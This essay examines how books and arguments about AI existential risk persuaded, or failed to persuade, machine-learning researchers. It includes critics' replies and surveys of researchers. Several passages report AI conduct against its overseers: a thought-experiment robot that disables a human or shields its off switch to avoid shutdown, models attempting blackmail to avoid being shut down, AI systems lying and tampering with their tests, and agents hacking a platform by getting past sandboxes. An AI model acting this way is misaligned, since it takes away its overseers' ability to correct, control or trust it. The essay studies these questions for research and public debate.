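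Bengio explains the advantage in his essay, crediting a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge. People can pass on what they know only by slow means such as speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. Identical copies of a neural network can share what each has learned by exchanging the numbers that store it. For a network with a trillion of these numbers, at 16 bits each, this would take about 13,000 years at the speed of speech but under three minutes over a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second. If Hinton is right, machines that reach human-level intelligence will soon surpass it.

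This argument is about how computers work, and somebody could have made it in 2014 without any new technology. Bostrom had argued that machine intelligence could greatly exceed human intelligence. Hinton took the possibility seriously only after seeing how well digital networks performed, so he seems to have needed a demonstration even for a general claim that he could have accepted from a book.

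### Why nearness mattered so much

On this view, Russell and Christian could explain why powerful AI would be hard to control, but they couldn't convince readers that it was coming soon. A researcher could accept their reasoning and still think the problem was one for a later generation to solve, as Bengio did.

Some invented numbers can illustrate this effect. Suppose a researcher's concern depends on the chance that people lose control of human-level AI within the next 20 years. She estimates this by multiplying the chance that such AI arrives in that time by the chance that people then fail to control it.

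| | 20% chance that people fail to control it | 40% chance that people fail to control it |
|---|---|---|
| **5% chance that it arrives within 20 years** | 1% | 2% |
| **90% chance that it arrives within 20 years** | 18% | 36% |

A very persuasive book might double an academic's estimate of how likely people are to fail, from 20% to 40%. If she still thinks human-level AI is distant, her estimate of the overall risk rises from 1% to 2%, which she could easily ignore. If she never reads the book but ChatGPT convinces her that human-level AI is near, her estimate rises from 1% to 18%.

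Russell used his asteroid example to argue that even a distant risk needs attention now, but Bengio had read the book and still felt that existential risk could wait. Better writing would probably not have helped much, because few people in 2019, Russell included, had good evidence that AI would improve so quickly.

Progress also weakened the airbag objection. Bengio had assumed that dangerous AI would be so different from current systems that nobody could usefully prepare for it. GPT-4 made it more plausible that dangerous AI would be a larger version of an existing system, in which case researchers could start studying its faults immediately.

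LeCun saw the same progress and was not persuaded, so nearness doesn't explain everything. Goldman reports that he has said he doesn't think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. In the 2019 discussion, he rejected Russell's argument outright, while Bengio thought it might be right. Two people are far too few to settle the question, but this pattern is what we would expect if progress mostly alarmed researchers who had already accepted that powerful AI might be hard to control.

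### Did earlier reading affect how researchers saw ChatGPT?

The books might therefore have mattered later than expected. In the table, the book adds only one percentage point to the researcher's estimate while AI seems distant, but 18 once AI seems near. She would correctly say that ChatGPT had changed her mind, but half of her final estimate would also depend on a book she had read years before.

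Bengio says something similar in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview recorded in autumn 2023. If someone had asked him five or ten years earlier whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have said that people would simply build machines that did what people wanted. When he read Russell's book in 2019, it "started to dawn" on him that this would not be so easy. Then his timeline changed, and "one plus one equals two". In this account, one premise came from Russell and the other from ChatGPT. This gives the book a larger role than the essay does, though the two accounts are compatible.

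It is much harder to tell whether he needed the book. After ChatGPT, he returned to the subject, read more about safety, and then concluded that nobody knew how to control an AI agent. He might have learned the same thing in a few weeks in 2023 even if he had never heard of Russell. He had also met the idea elsewhere. About a decade before the interview, he supervised the master's degree of David Krueger, who was already very concerned about existential risk, but Bengio says he didn't pay much attention. Krueger could explain the problem in person and in technical language, but this did no more to change Bengio's research than Russell's book later did.

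These books may have contributed to Hinton's alarm, even if he read none of them. He told Rothman that getting more control is a "very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals", which is Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. He may have worked this out himself, read it somewhere, or picked it up from colleagues. By 2023 researchers had been arguing about it in public for years, so a book could have influenced people who never opened it.

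Bengio does think reading matters. He told Obsolete, laughing, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from perhaps 0.1% to 5%. He thought most of the others were still uncomfortable with the question, partly because they would have to read about the risks to understand them. If he is right, using ChatGPT was not enough to persuade most of his colleagues, and the books may have been more useful to researchers who read them after 2022 than to those who read them when they came out.

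### An older kind of argument in 2025

If academics had mostly been waiting for evidence that AI was near, that evidence should also have made them more receptive to the philosophical framing, even if nobody improved the arguments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, is a rough test of this. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, the first part explains why AI is dangerous, the second tells a story about how a disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do about it. Alexander says MIRI was deliberately blunt because it thought the public was sick of cautious messages.

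The best evidence for this view from an academic comes from Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes in the book that around 2008, he and most of his computer science colleagues considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature", even if they were possible in theory. He now calls what systems such as ChatGPT can do the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime, and he notes that AI systems have already lied to people to achieve a goal and tampered with the tests used to score them. He finished the draft convinced that governments should be more cautious, and wanted everyone who cares about the future to read it.

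Aaronson regrets that it took "empirical reality" as well as superb writing to make him see the risk. The book can't have introduced him to the subject, because he had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Although he has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's conclusion, he still doubts some of Yudkowsky and Soares's main premises. He isn't sure that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way that matters in practice, and he suspects that real obstacles would slow down an AI that tried to cover the Earth in self-replicating machines.

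In 2008 Aaronson also objected by asking people who shared Yudkowsky's worries what they wanted him to do about them, and he still thinks the question was fair. By 2025 they had obvious answers, such as safety regulation and alignment research. One of his readers commented that the people who started worrying early had achieved nothing significant with their ten-year head start. Aaronson replied that they may even have made things worse, because Yudkowsky's warnings drew the attention of people like Elon Musk to powerful AI and so helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the old arguments did influence researchers, though partly by hastening the progress that later alarmed them.

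Other readers repeated objections that critics had made to Bostrom a decade earlier. One called takeover scenarios "futuristic" junk that distracted from current problems. Another complained that every story of an AI apocalypse eventually requires the AI to work like magic, and that nobody could test claims about machines that don't exist. It is unclear how many of these commenters were academics, but they had seen the same progress as Aaronson.

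The book, too, only partly fits the philosophical framing. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier writes that roughly its first two-thirds repeat a story that MIRI's founders and allies had mostly told online between 2005 and 2008. But the book also discusses at length how companies train modern neural networks. Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI herself, thought that Yudkowsky and Soares used facts about current systems when these helped their case and relied on pure reason when they didn't. She also wrote that the best argument that extremely advanced AI might exist is that "pretty advanced" AI already does. Readers persuaded by the book could therefore have been responding to its philosophy, its modern examples, or their own experience with chatbots.

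Aaronson (2026) announced in February that he was hosting Soares at his university for a short talk and discussion about the book. Ten years earlier, AI researchers had complained when their own conference let Bostrom speak. Universities may have become more willing to listen, but Aaronson had recommended the book before it was published, so his invitation is weak evidence about anyone else in the department.

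## The view that the technical framing leaves the main objections standing

Some academics rejected the technical version of the argument even though they knew a leading AI researcher was making it. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature* in October 2019 under the title "Raging robots, hapless humans". He was not convinced that a second intelligent species would ever arrive. Melanie Mitchell criticised Russell in the *New York Times* at the end of that month, and Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued with him on Facebook. Kanta Dihal, who led a University of Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI, liked the book but thought too many people were writing about its subject.

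Dislike of outsiders can't explain these reactions. The critics' main objections were also older than the book, so they are a fair test of how much the technical framing added.

### Would an intelligent machine get its instructions so wrong?

Leslie was scornful about Russell's examples of machines with the wrong objective. In one, a household robot roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child. In another, a medical AI gives everybody tumours because this is the quickest way to find a cure for cancer. In a third, a machine asphyxiates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. "One struggles to identify any intelligence here," Leslie wrote. He blamed Russell's definition, which counts a machine as intelligent to the degree that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Leslie called this "blinkered" and thought it would appeal mainly to economists and to engineers who write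 reward functions.

Part of this objection is about the word "intelligent". The cancer machine would still give everybody tumours if it were called effective instead. Leslie would need to show that nobody could build a machine that effective without also giving it better judgement.

Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discussed Russell's example of a climate control system that lowers carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. She thought Russell and Bostrom were imagining an impossible mixture, a machine with all the flexibility of a human mind and the speed and precision of a computer, but no common sense. Human intelligence, she argued, is a single system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are hard to separate from the ability to reason. Even apparent defects such as biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent.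 She concluded that a general AI would develop its goals along with the rest of its intelligence by living in human society, and that common sense and values would restrain how it pursued them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this.

She also borrowed a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but nobody can use them to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have just as little access to its own circuits. This is a poor reason for comfort, because people who can't add quickly use calculators, and a thinking machine could use one directly.

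Russell answered the rest as he had answered Rodney Brooks, by arguing that a machine could know it was causing problems for people and have no reason to stop. In his view, if the best plan for reaching a goal harms people, the harm must involve something they left out of the goal. He credited the underlying point to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who denied that intelligence alone leads anyone to the right goals. Similarly, a good tax adviser may know exactly what lawmakers intended and still help clients get round it.

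This reply works against anyone who thinks the climate system would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions. It works less well against Mitchell, who claims that a machine couldn't become generally intelligent without acquiring some human values. Russell considered it obvious that goals and ability are separate, because reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward. The algorithms do accept any reward, but Mitchell doubts that anything built so simply could ever have general intelligence, so his argument assumes the point she disputes. Her own evidence comes only from humans, though, and it isn't very reassuring, because plenty of people with common sense and a normal upbringing have done terrible things to get what they wanted.

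Mitchell returned to the subject in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, published in Quanta Magazine in December 2022. She began with an old computer that had a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which worked surprisingly often when she typed it after an error. She then told two stories that would have fitted into Christian's book. A researcher found that an image classifier was sorting images by how long each file took to open. A programmer rewarded his Roomba for speed and punished it when its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards.

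By then Mitchell had taken in the technical examples and thought that getting machines to do what people mean was an important problem. She still rejected the conclusion about extinction, and argued that without a scientific theory of intelligence, researchers couldn't even define the alignment problem. She wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that intelligence can exist separately from goals and values, with people inserting them afterward.

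But Russell doesn't want people to insert goals either. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, reports that Russell thought a similar description of alignment in the magazine was a straw man. If Mitchell is right that a general AI would form its own goals as it developed, its makers would have less control over those goals than Russell's standard model gives them. She expected the process to go well because the machine would grow up among people, but her argument only shows that its goals would be hard to choose.

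Mitchell also disagreed with Christian, who had suggested that the human comparisons behind the simulated robot's backflip might one day teach machines to be helpful or kind. She thought he underestimated how much such ideas depend on context. People want an AI system to be truthful, for example, but not when the truth would betray a secret or put someone in danger. Christian has turned out to be closer to right about helpfulness. OpenAI used similar human comparisons to train ChatGPT, which it released a few weeks before her essay. Her point about context still matters, since a system can learn what people usually prefer and go wrong in a case nobody asked them about.

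### Does a machine need an instinct to survive?

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* article by Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and LeCun, who was then at Facebook, argues from biology that AI systems have no reason to want power or even survival. Animals want to survive because natural selection built that desire into them, and AI systems never went through natural selection. Zador and LeCun thought people tend to associate intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped individual primates dominate others. They gave orangutans as a counterexample, since orangutans are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

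Russell replied on Facebook with a mathematical version of his coffee robot, which appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions change its situation with certain probabilities and some outcomes earn a reward. The robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human.

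Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human switches off the robot is p. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody has given the robot a fear of death.

Zador asked why attacking people would be the coffee robot's best solution. People might retaliate, or build robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to withstand that could put a force field around its off switch instead. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes. Such a car would kill people, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He said that designers would likewise include safeguards in the robot's objective.

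Some invented numbers show what these replies achieve. Let p be 1%, and give the robot the options that came up in the discussion:

| What the robot does | Russell's example | With a 5% risk that retaliation stops the coffee | With a penalty of 0.5 for harming anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the human | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Shields its off switch | Not available | 1 | 1 |

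Zador and LeCun were right that a modest risk or penalty makes violence a bad plan. But the robot then protects its switch in a way that hurts nobody, as Zador himself suggested. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The designers could also penalize shielding the switch. If they thought of every way to resist and penalized each one by more than 0.01, the robot would leave the human alone. The mathematics therefore shows that a machine will resist if it can do so in a way that lowers its expected reward by less than the risk of being switched off does, not that every machine will resist.

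Zador's best contribution was to ask how common such solutions are. He compared Russell's robot to someone who must find two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638. The answer is correct, but there are endless others and there is no reason to prefer it. Alex Turner, in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought everyone was confused about this. He thought they should have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine will learn to seek it, given what they believed about its possible objectives. Russell had claimed only that one example existed. He called the result a simple mathematical observation, which it is, but one example can't show that the behaviour is typical.

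LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of coffee but not of a job that never ends, such as keeping carbon dioxide at a certain level. As another safeguard, he proposed a second machine built only to stop dangerous ones. He thought it would always beat a general-purpose machine with similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, who was in effect moderating, understood Russell's worry to be that these guard machines would have weapons and could also have the wrong objective.

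The two sides came closest when they discussed Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as routine, because people notice bad side effects and change the objective. Russell replied that it proved his case, because LeCun had said only very stupid people would put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine, and Facebook had done just that with a system that reached billions of people.

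LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict everything a set of incentives will do, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so whenever something goes wrong. He thought they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow couldn't change.

That was a fair summary, but a lot depends on "somehow". LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. If the coffee argument is right, a capable machine has the same reason to prevent that rewrite as to protect its off switch, since a robot with a new objective may not fetch the coffee. Bengio raised the possibility that a very intelligent system would foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun answered that people could build an equally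 powerful AI to set it, and mentioned the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges the images or other output of a second neural network. Bengio pointed out that such discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed, the second network tends to settle on one kind of output that it rates highly, which is much like reward hacking.

LeCun finally fell back on restating the airbag objection. He wrote that the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem but Russell would not.

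Russell's reply fully answers the claim that a machine must have evolved to want to survive. LeCun more or less conceded this when he said that he understood the argument but considered it relevant only in a "fantasy world" of brilliant engineers who set moronic objectives. His remaining objection was a forecast about how careful engineers would be, which no Markov decision process can settle. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions that language models have since attempted blackmail in simulations to avoid being shut down, though they learned from text written by people, who did evolve. The premise that machines don't evolve may also become less true. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that AI capable of evolving might be dangerous long before it reached human-level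 intelligence.

### Do present harms matter more?

Dihal (2020) raised a different kind of objection, which would stand even if Russell were right about coffee robots. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, her review for *Physics Today*, called *Human Compatible* one of the clearest introductions to AI and praised its jokes. She retold Russell's story about a World Economic Forum meeting where he guessed, off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Within two hours, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots. Dihal sympathised with researchers who had to work in that atmosphere.

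She complained that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about more pressing matters such as algorithmic injustice. She thought superintelligence was a significantly smaller risk to today's children than a climate disaster or a world war that would leave them "rubbing sticks together for fire". She added that AI was already contributing to such dangers, for instance through the electricity that servers use.

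The technical framing suited Dihal very well, but it didn't change her priorities. Russell covers social media and misuse at length, and she called his discussion of current ethical problems commendable. Her review suggests a weakness in using present failures to introduce future ones, because readers who learn that algorithms are already harming people may reasonably conclude that fixing those algorithms should come first.

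Work on current harms and work on catastrophe compete for money, newspaper space and doctoral students, all of which are limited. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who are both worried about AI risk, give the usual reply that nobody has to choose. They argue that critics invent the scarcity, and that work on safe machines would help with many of the problems the critics would rather address. But the two kinds of work only partly overlap, since a fairer risk score for defendants wouldn't stop a boat-racing program from circling a lagoon. Mitchell's essay in Quanta Magazine described "something of an AI culture war" by 2022 between people worried about current harms and people worried about catastrophe, with little overlap between the two communities. Zador also called killer robots a distraction, although he conceded that they might stand for every frightening result of a powerful technology.

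Dihal's comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Even if climate change is a much greater danger than superintelligence, it might make sense to move some researchers to AI safety if far fewer people were working on it. That depends on how much good the next researcher would do in each field, and neither Dihal nor Russell gave figures for this. Russell's point about preparation time shows that some people should start early, but not how many.

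Russell and Dihal also disagreed less than the tone of their dispute suggests. Russell ended his chapter on the critics with Scott Alexander's proposal that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary parts of the problem. Dihal agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stressed "a few". Russell had also said he wanted to reorient the whole field of AI, though, which would take far more than a few people. On this objection, the technical framing mostly restates the case for concern in more familiar terms. It explains how a bad objective leads to harm, which Dihal didn't dispute.

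### The critics in 2025 and 2026

LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, has hardly changed his view. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

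Russell could have used the same sentence as a warning, because he fears a machine that does exactly what people ask. LeCun finds this comforting, since people can ask for something better and build a stronger sandbox. But the incident counts against his 2019 argument that nobody clever enough to build a very powerful machine would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies has now built terrible safeguards. Still, these agents were not superintelligent, and LeCun considers such failures "totally preventable".

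He repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as calling an AI takeover science fiction and saying that AI development, with proper safety standards, is safer than building jets. He expects AI to improve gradually, with no sudden leap to a machine that could rule humanity. He worries instead about a few companies controlling AI, because "it will mediate all of our information diet" (quoted by TVW).

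Mitchell has had more exposure to the argument than almost any other sceptic. She debated Russell on a podcast, as Jeremie Harris mentions in *Existential risk from AI*, and later joined LeCun in a debate against Bengio and Max Tegmark. According to a comment on the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, she treated existential risk from AI in that debate as "ungrounded speculation". Her 2019 forecast that general AI would take many decades, if not centuries, now looks far too slow. But she hasn't ignored the newer evidence. In July 2025, she announced in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, that her last column for *Science* was about why chatbots lie, gaslight and blackmail.

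She distrusts the language people use for such behaviour. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes her as saying that words like "thinking" and "understanding" are glibly applied to processes that are nothing like human thought. In June 2025 she told Nordell, in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, that commercial pressure rewards AI companies for moving fast without thinking deeply about what their products do, and that competition with China is often an excuse to avoid regulation. Someone could share these concerns and want AI companies to be much more careful without accepting Russell's argument about survival.

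Other sceptics now focus on a later step, from a machine with harmful goals to one that kills everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety engineer at OpenAI, asks for falsifiable claims, much as Tom Dietterich asked Bostrom for an experiment ten years earlier. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily turn the design for a lethal virus into a real one. The temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right, and he thinks the attempt would probably fail. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They couldn't rule it out, but concluded that each route would need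 human action and would face serious obstacles.

Reward functions have little to do with this objection, because they may explain why a machine would do something harmful but not how it would gain access to a laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, suggested to Scripps News that a much smarter system might trick a person into making the virus and releasing it. His answer, like Bostrom's in 2014, depends on what a machine far more capable than today's could persuade people to do.

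## Which kinds of writing persuade machine-learning researchers, and of what

Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun had public positions to defend, but most machine learning researchers have never published an opinion about AI risk. In a small 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, and the machine learning researcher Collin Burns tried to find out what these researchers think of the arguments. They picked authors at random from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and gave them eight short introductions to AI safety. About 28 went through all eight and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

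### Eight introductions to AI safety

Five of the eight pieces came from AI researchers. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley wrote about how AI systems can change qualitatively as they grow, and Sam Bowman of New York University urged fellow language researchers to engage with safety. John Schulman of OpenAI reviewed common arguments about alignment, and Paul Christiano described current work on it. The fifth, Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), is a short essay about what objectives leave out.

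The other three authors weren't AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk for Open Philanthropy, explained why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed existential risk from power-seeking AI. Gates's *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* introduced alignment and existential risk, then presented early results from interviews with researchers.

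The table shows each piece's rank on the three measures. Pieces with similar scores share a rank, and Christiano's talk has no rank for agreement.

| Piece by | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | – | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
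| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

The more philosophical pieces did worst, as people who favour the technical framing would expect. Russell's essay ranked in the middle, and readers found it about as informative as Cotra's. It was eight years old by then, so some readers may have already known its argument.

Gates's talk came second, which counts somewhat against the view that academics mainly care who is speaking. But much of the talk was about what AI researchers think, so the audience was hearing from people like themselves. The participants also knew that Gates was running the study and hadn't paid them yet, which may have made them rate the talk more favourably. Gates doubted that this made much difference, because they had been happy to criticise the talk.

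Many of the written comments resembled the audience's reactions to Bostrom's 2016 talk in Phoenix. Readers wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they disliked philosophical approaches, a focus on existential risk and appeals to fear. They asked for realism and empirical evidence. Yet Steinhardt, whom they liked best, argues that machine learning researchers underrate a philosophical approach, which considers very advanced systems and uses thought experiments. He contrasts it with an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems. Perhaps readers were more willing to hear this from a colleague who also took the engineering approach seriously.

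With only 28 readers, a few people's tastes could have moved a piece several places in the ranking. Everyone received the pieces in the same order, and someone might react very differently to Carlsmith when reading it first than after reading Steinhardt. The pilot also can't show whether readers were responding to the author or the argument. One commenter suggested showing researchers the same texts under different authors' names, but Gates didn't expect to have the resources for that.

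The pilot has two bigger problems as evidence about Russell's and Christian's books. First, nobody read a book for the pilot, and a short essay can't do what *Human Compatible* does over ten chapters. Second, Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any of the pieces had changed readers' minds.

### What researchers accepted in conversation

Gates had asked about changes of mind in the interviews, though these tested the effect of conversation, not writing. In February and March 2022, Gates spoke with 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's *Interviews* page, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Most worked at universities, and many were doctoral students. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment.

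Gates explained the problem much as Russell does. Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI chief executive that is told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out that such wishes are technically difficult to translate into something a machine can optimise. The researchers then said what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

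The second argument was about instrumental goals. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. It needs their approval, which they base on a one-page memo, so it leaves some information out of the memo.

Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said the same of the argument about instrumental goals. These figures overstate support for both arguments, because at least 18 of those who called the alignment argument valid also called it invalid at another point, and at least 15 did the same with the instrumental goals argument. One person did most of the categorizing of answers, and nobody checked all of it.

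Researchers' specialities may affect which technical arguments persuade them. About 70% of those in reinforcement learning accepted the alignment argument, compared with 43% of those in computer vision, probably because people who write reward functions have seen one go wrong. For the argument about instrumental goals, the figures were much closer, at 58% and 53%. Experience with reward functions may therefore make researchers more likely to accept the first half of Russell's argument, but have little effect on whether they accept the half about off switches. Each group had only about 20 people, so the difference could also be due to chance.

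The researchers raised familiar objections. Those who rejected the argument about instrumental goals mostly thought that designers wouldn't write such an objective, or that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine. LeCun had made both objections to Russell. Others thought that engineers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that tests would catch problems before release. Seventeen researchers raised misuse of AI as a bigger concern.

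Gates emailed 86 of the researchers at the end of July, five to six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. Gates didn't ask what the effect was, so a researcher who came away more sceptical could also have answered yes. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect than those who hadn't.

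Researchers' stated interest in doing alignment research poorly predicted what they did later. Thirteen had said they might be interested, though almost all wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. None of the thirteen later reported doing anything new. The twelve people who did report doing something new had all either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it. Gates had also tended not to ask the most sceptical people, so interest was probably lower than the answers suggest.

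Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had a similar experience with a less formal approach. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with other doctoral students, ranging from quick chats beside a poster to invited talks. People were less likely to take him seriously when he began with extinction. They were more interested when he began with systems that people can't control, or with how hard it is to see what happens inside a neural network.

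A reader of the account pointed out that Hobbhahn's own poster warned of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than people. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did turn to extinction, but usually only after half an hour on other things, so he had changed the order of the argument more than its content.

Detailed arguments like Cotra's usually worked well for Hobbhahn, although her article did badly in the pilot. People may be more patient with a long argument when they can interrupt and object than when they are reading alone. Hobbhahn also found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even without peer review. One of the papers he recommended was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the data scientist Ada had seen as a list of good habits.

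Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He suggested this was because they had more to lose and had lived through more hype, but he had spoken to only a handful of professors. In Gates's interviews, the researchers who accepted both arguments had stronger citation records on average than those who didn't, so eminent researchers are not necessarily harder to persuade.

Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn that AI safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they did. They needed publications to get their next job and knew some academics didn't consider safety a serious subject. Many preferred to make their existing research sound like safety work, which Hobbhahn admits he once did himself. He eventually stopped trying to convert anyone and concentrated on explaining why some people worry.

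He also noticed that the people who took safety seriously tended to expect AI to transform the world soon. Gates's interviews suggest that this expectation is not fixed. Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might. Most of the nine thought it was at least 50 years away, and Yoshua Bengio's story suggests that such a distant prospect would not have changed their work.

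### Does reading change beliefs?

Neither Gates nor Hobbhahn had a comparison group, so they couldn't tell how much effect the argument itself had. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a better test because it reports a randomised experiment, with people who had training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

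Field took nine common beliefs from transcripts of Gates's interviews, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Participants rated their agreement with each one before and after a short reading. The survey assigned each person one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy;
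- *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a vivid account of the near future;
- a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which doesn't mention existential risk and served as the comparison.

Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four. None of the texts changed readers' beliefs by a statistically significant amount, though there was a slight trend towards more concern. The pilot's ratings are therefore not a reliable measure of persuasion, since researchers can think well of an argument without changing their minds.

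The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the difference between the effects of Russell's text and the *Wired* article would have had to be about 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A reading that took less than five minutes is unlikely to make that much difference, and a whole book might have a larger effect.

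Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But people who are worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the sample included safety researchers, who are worried and well read. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation by Russell should have helped, though one short excerpt is hardly a fair test.

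Most other recent studies tested the general public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction makes people forget about present problems. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained very concerned about current harms even after reading dramatic warnings. This is good evidence against the complaint that such warnings distract the public from current harms, but not against the worry about competition for research funding.

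Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise the public, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. Hobbhahn similarly advises starting with something other than extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues were advising campaigners, and someone can support a law because of job losses without having any opinion about reward functions.

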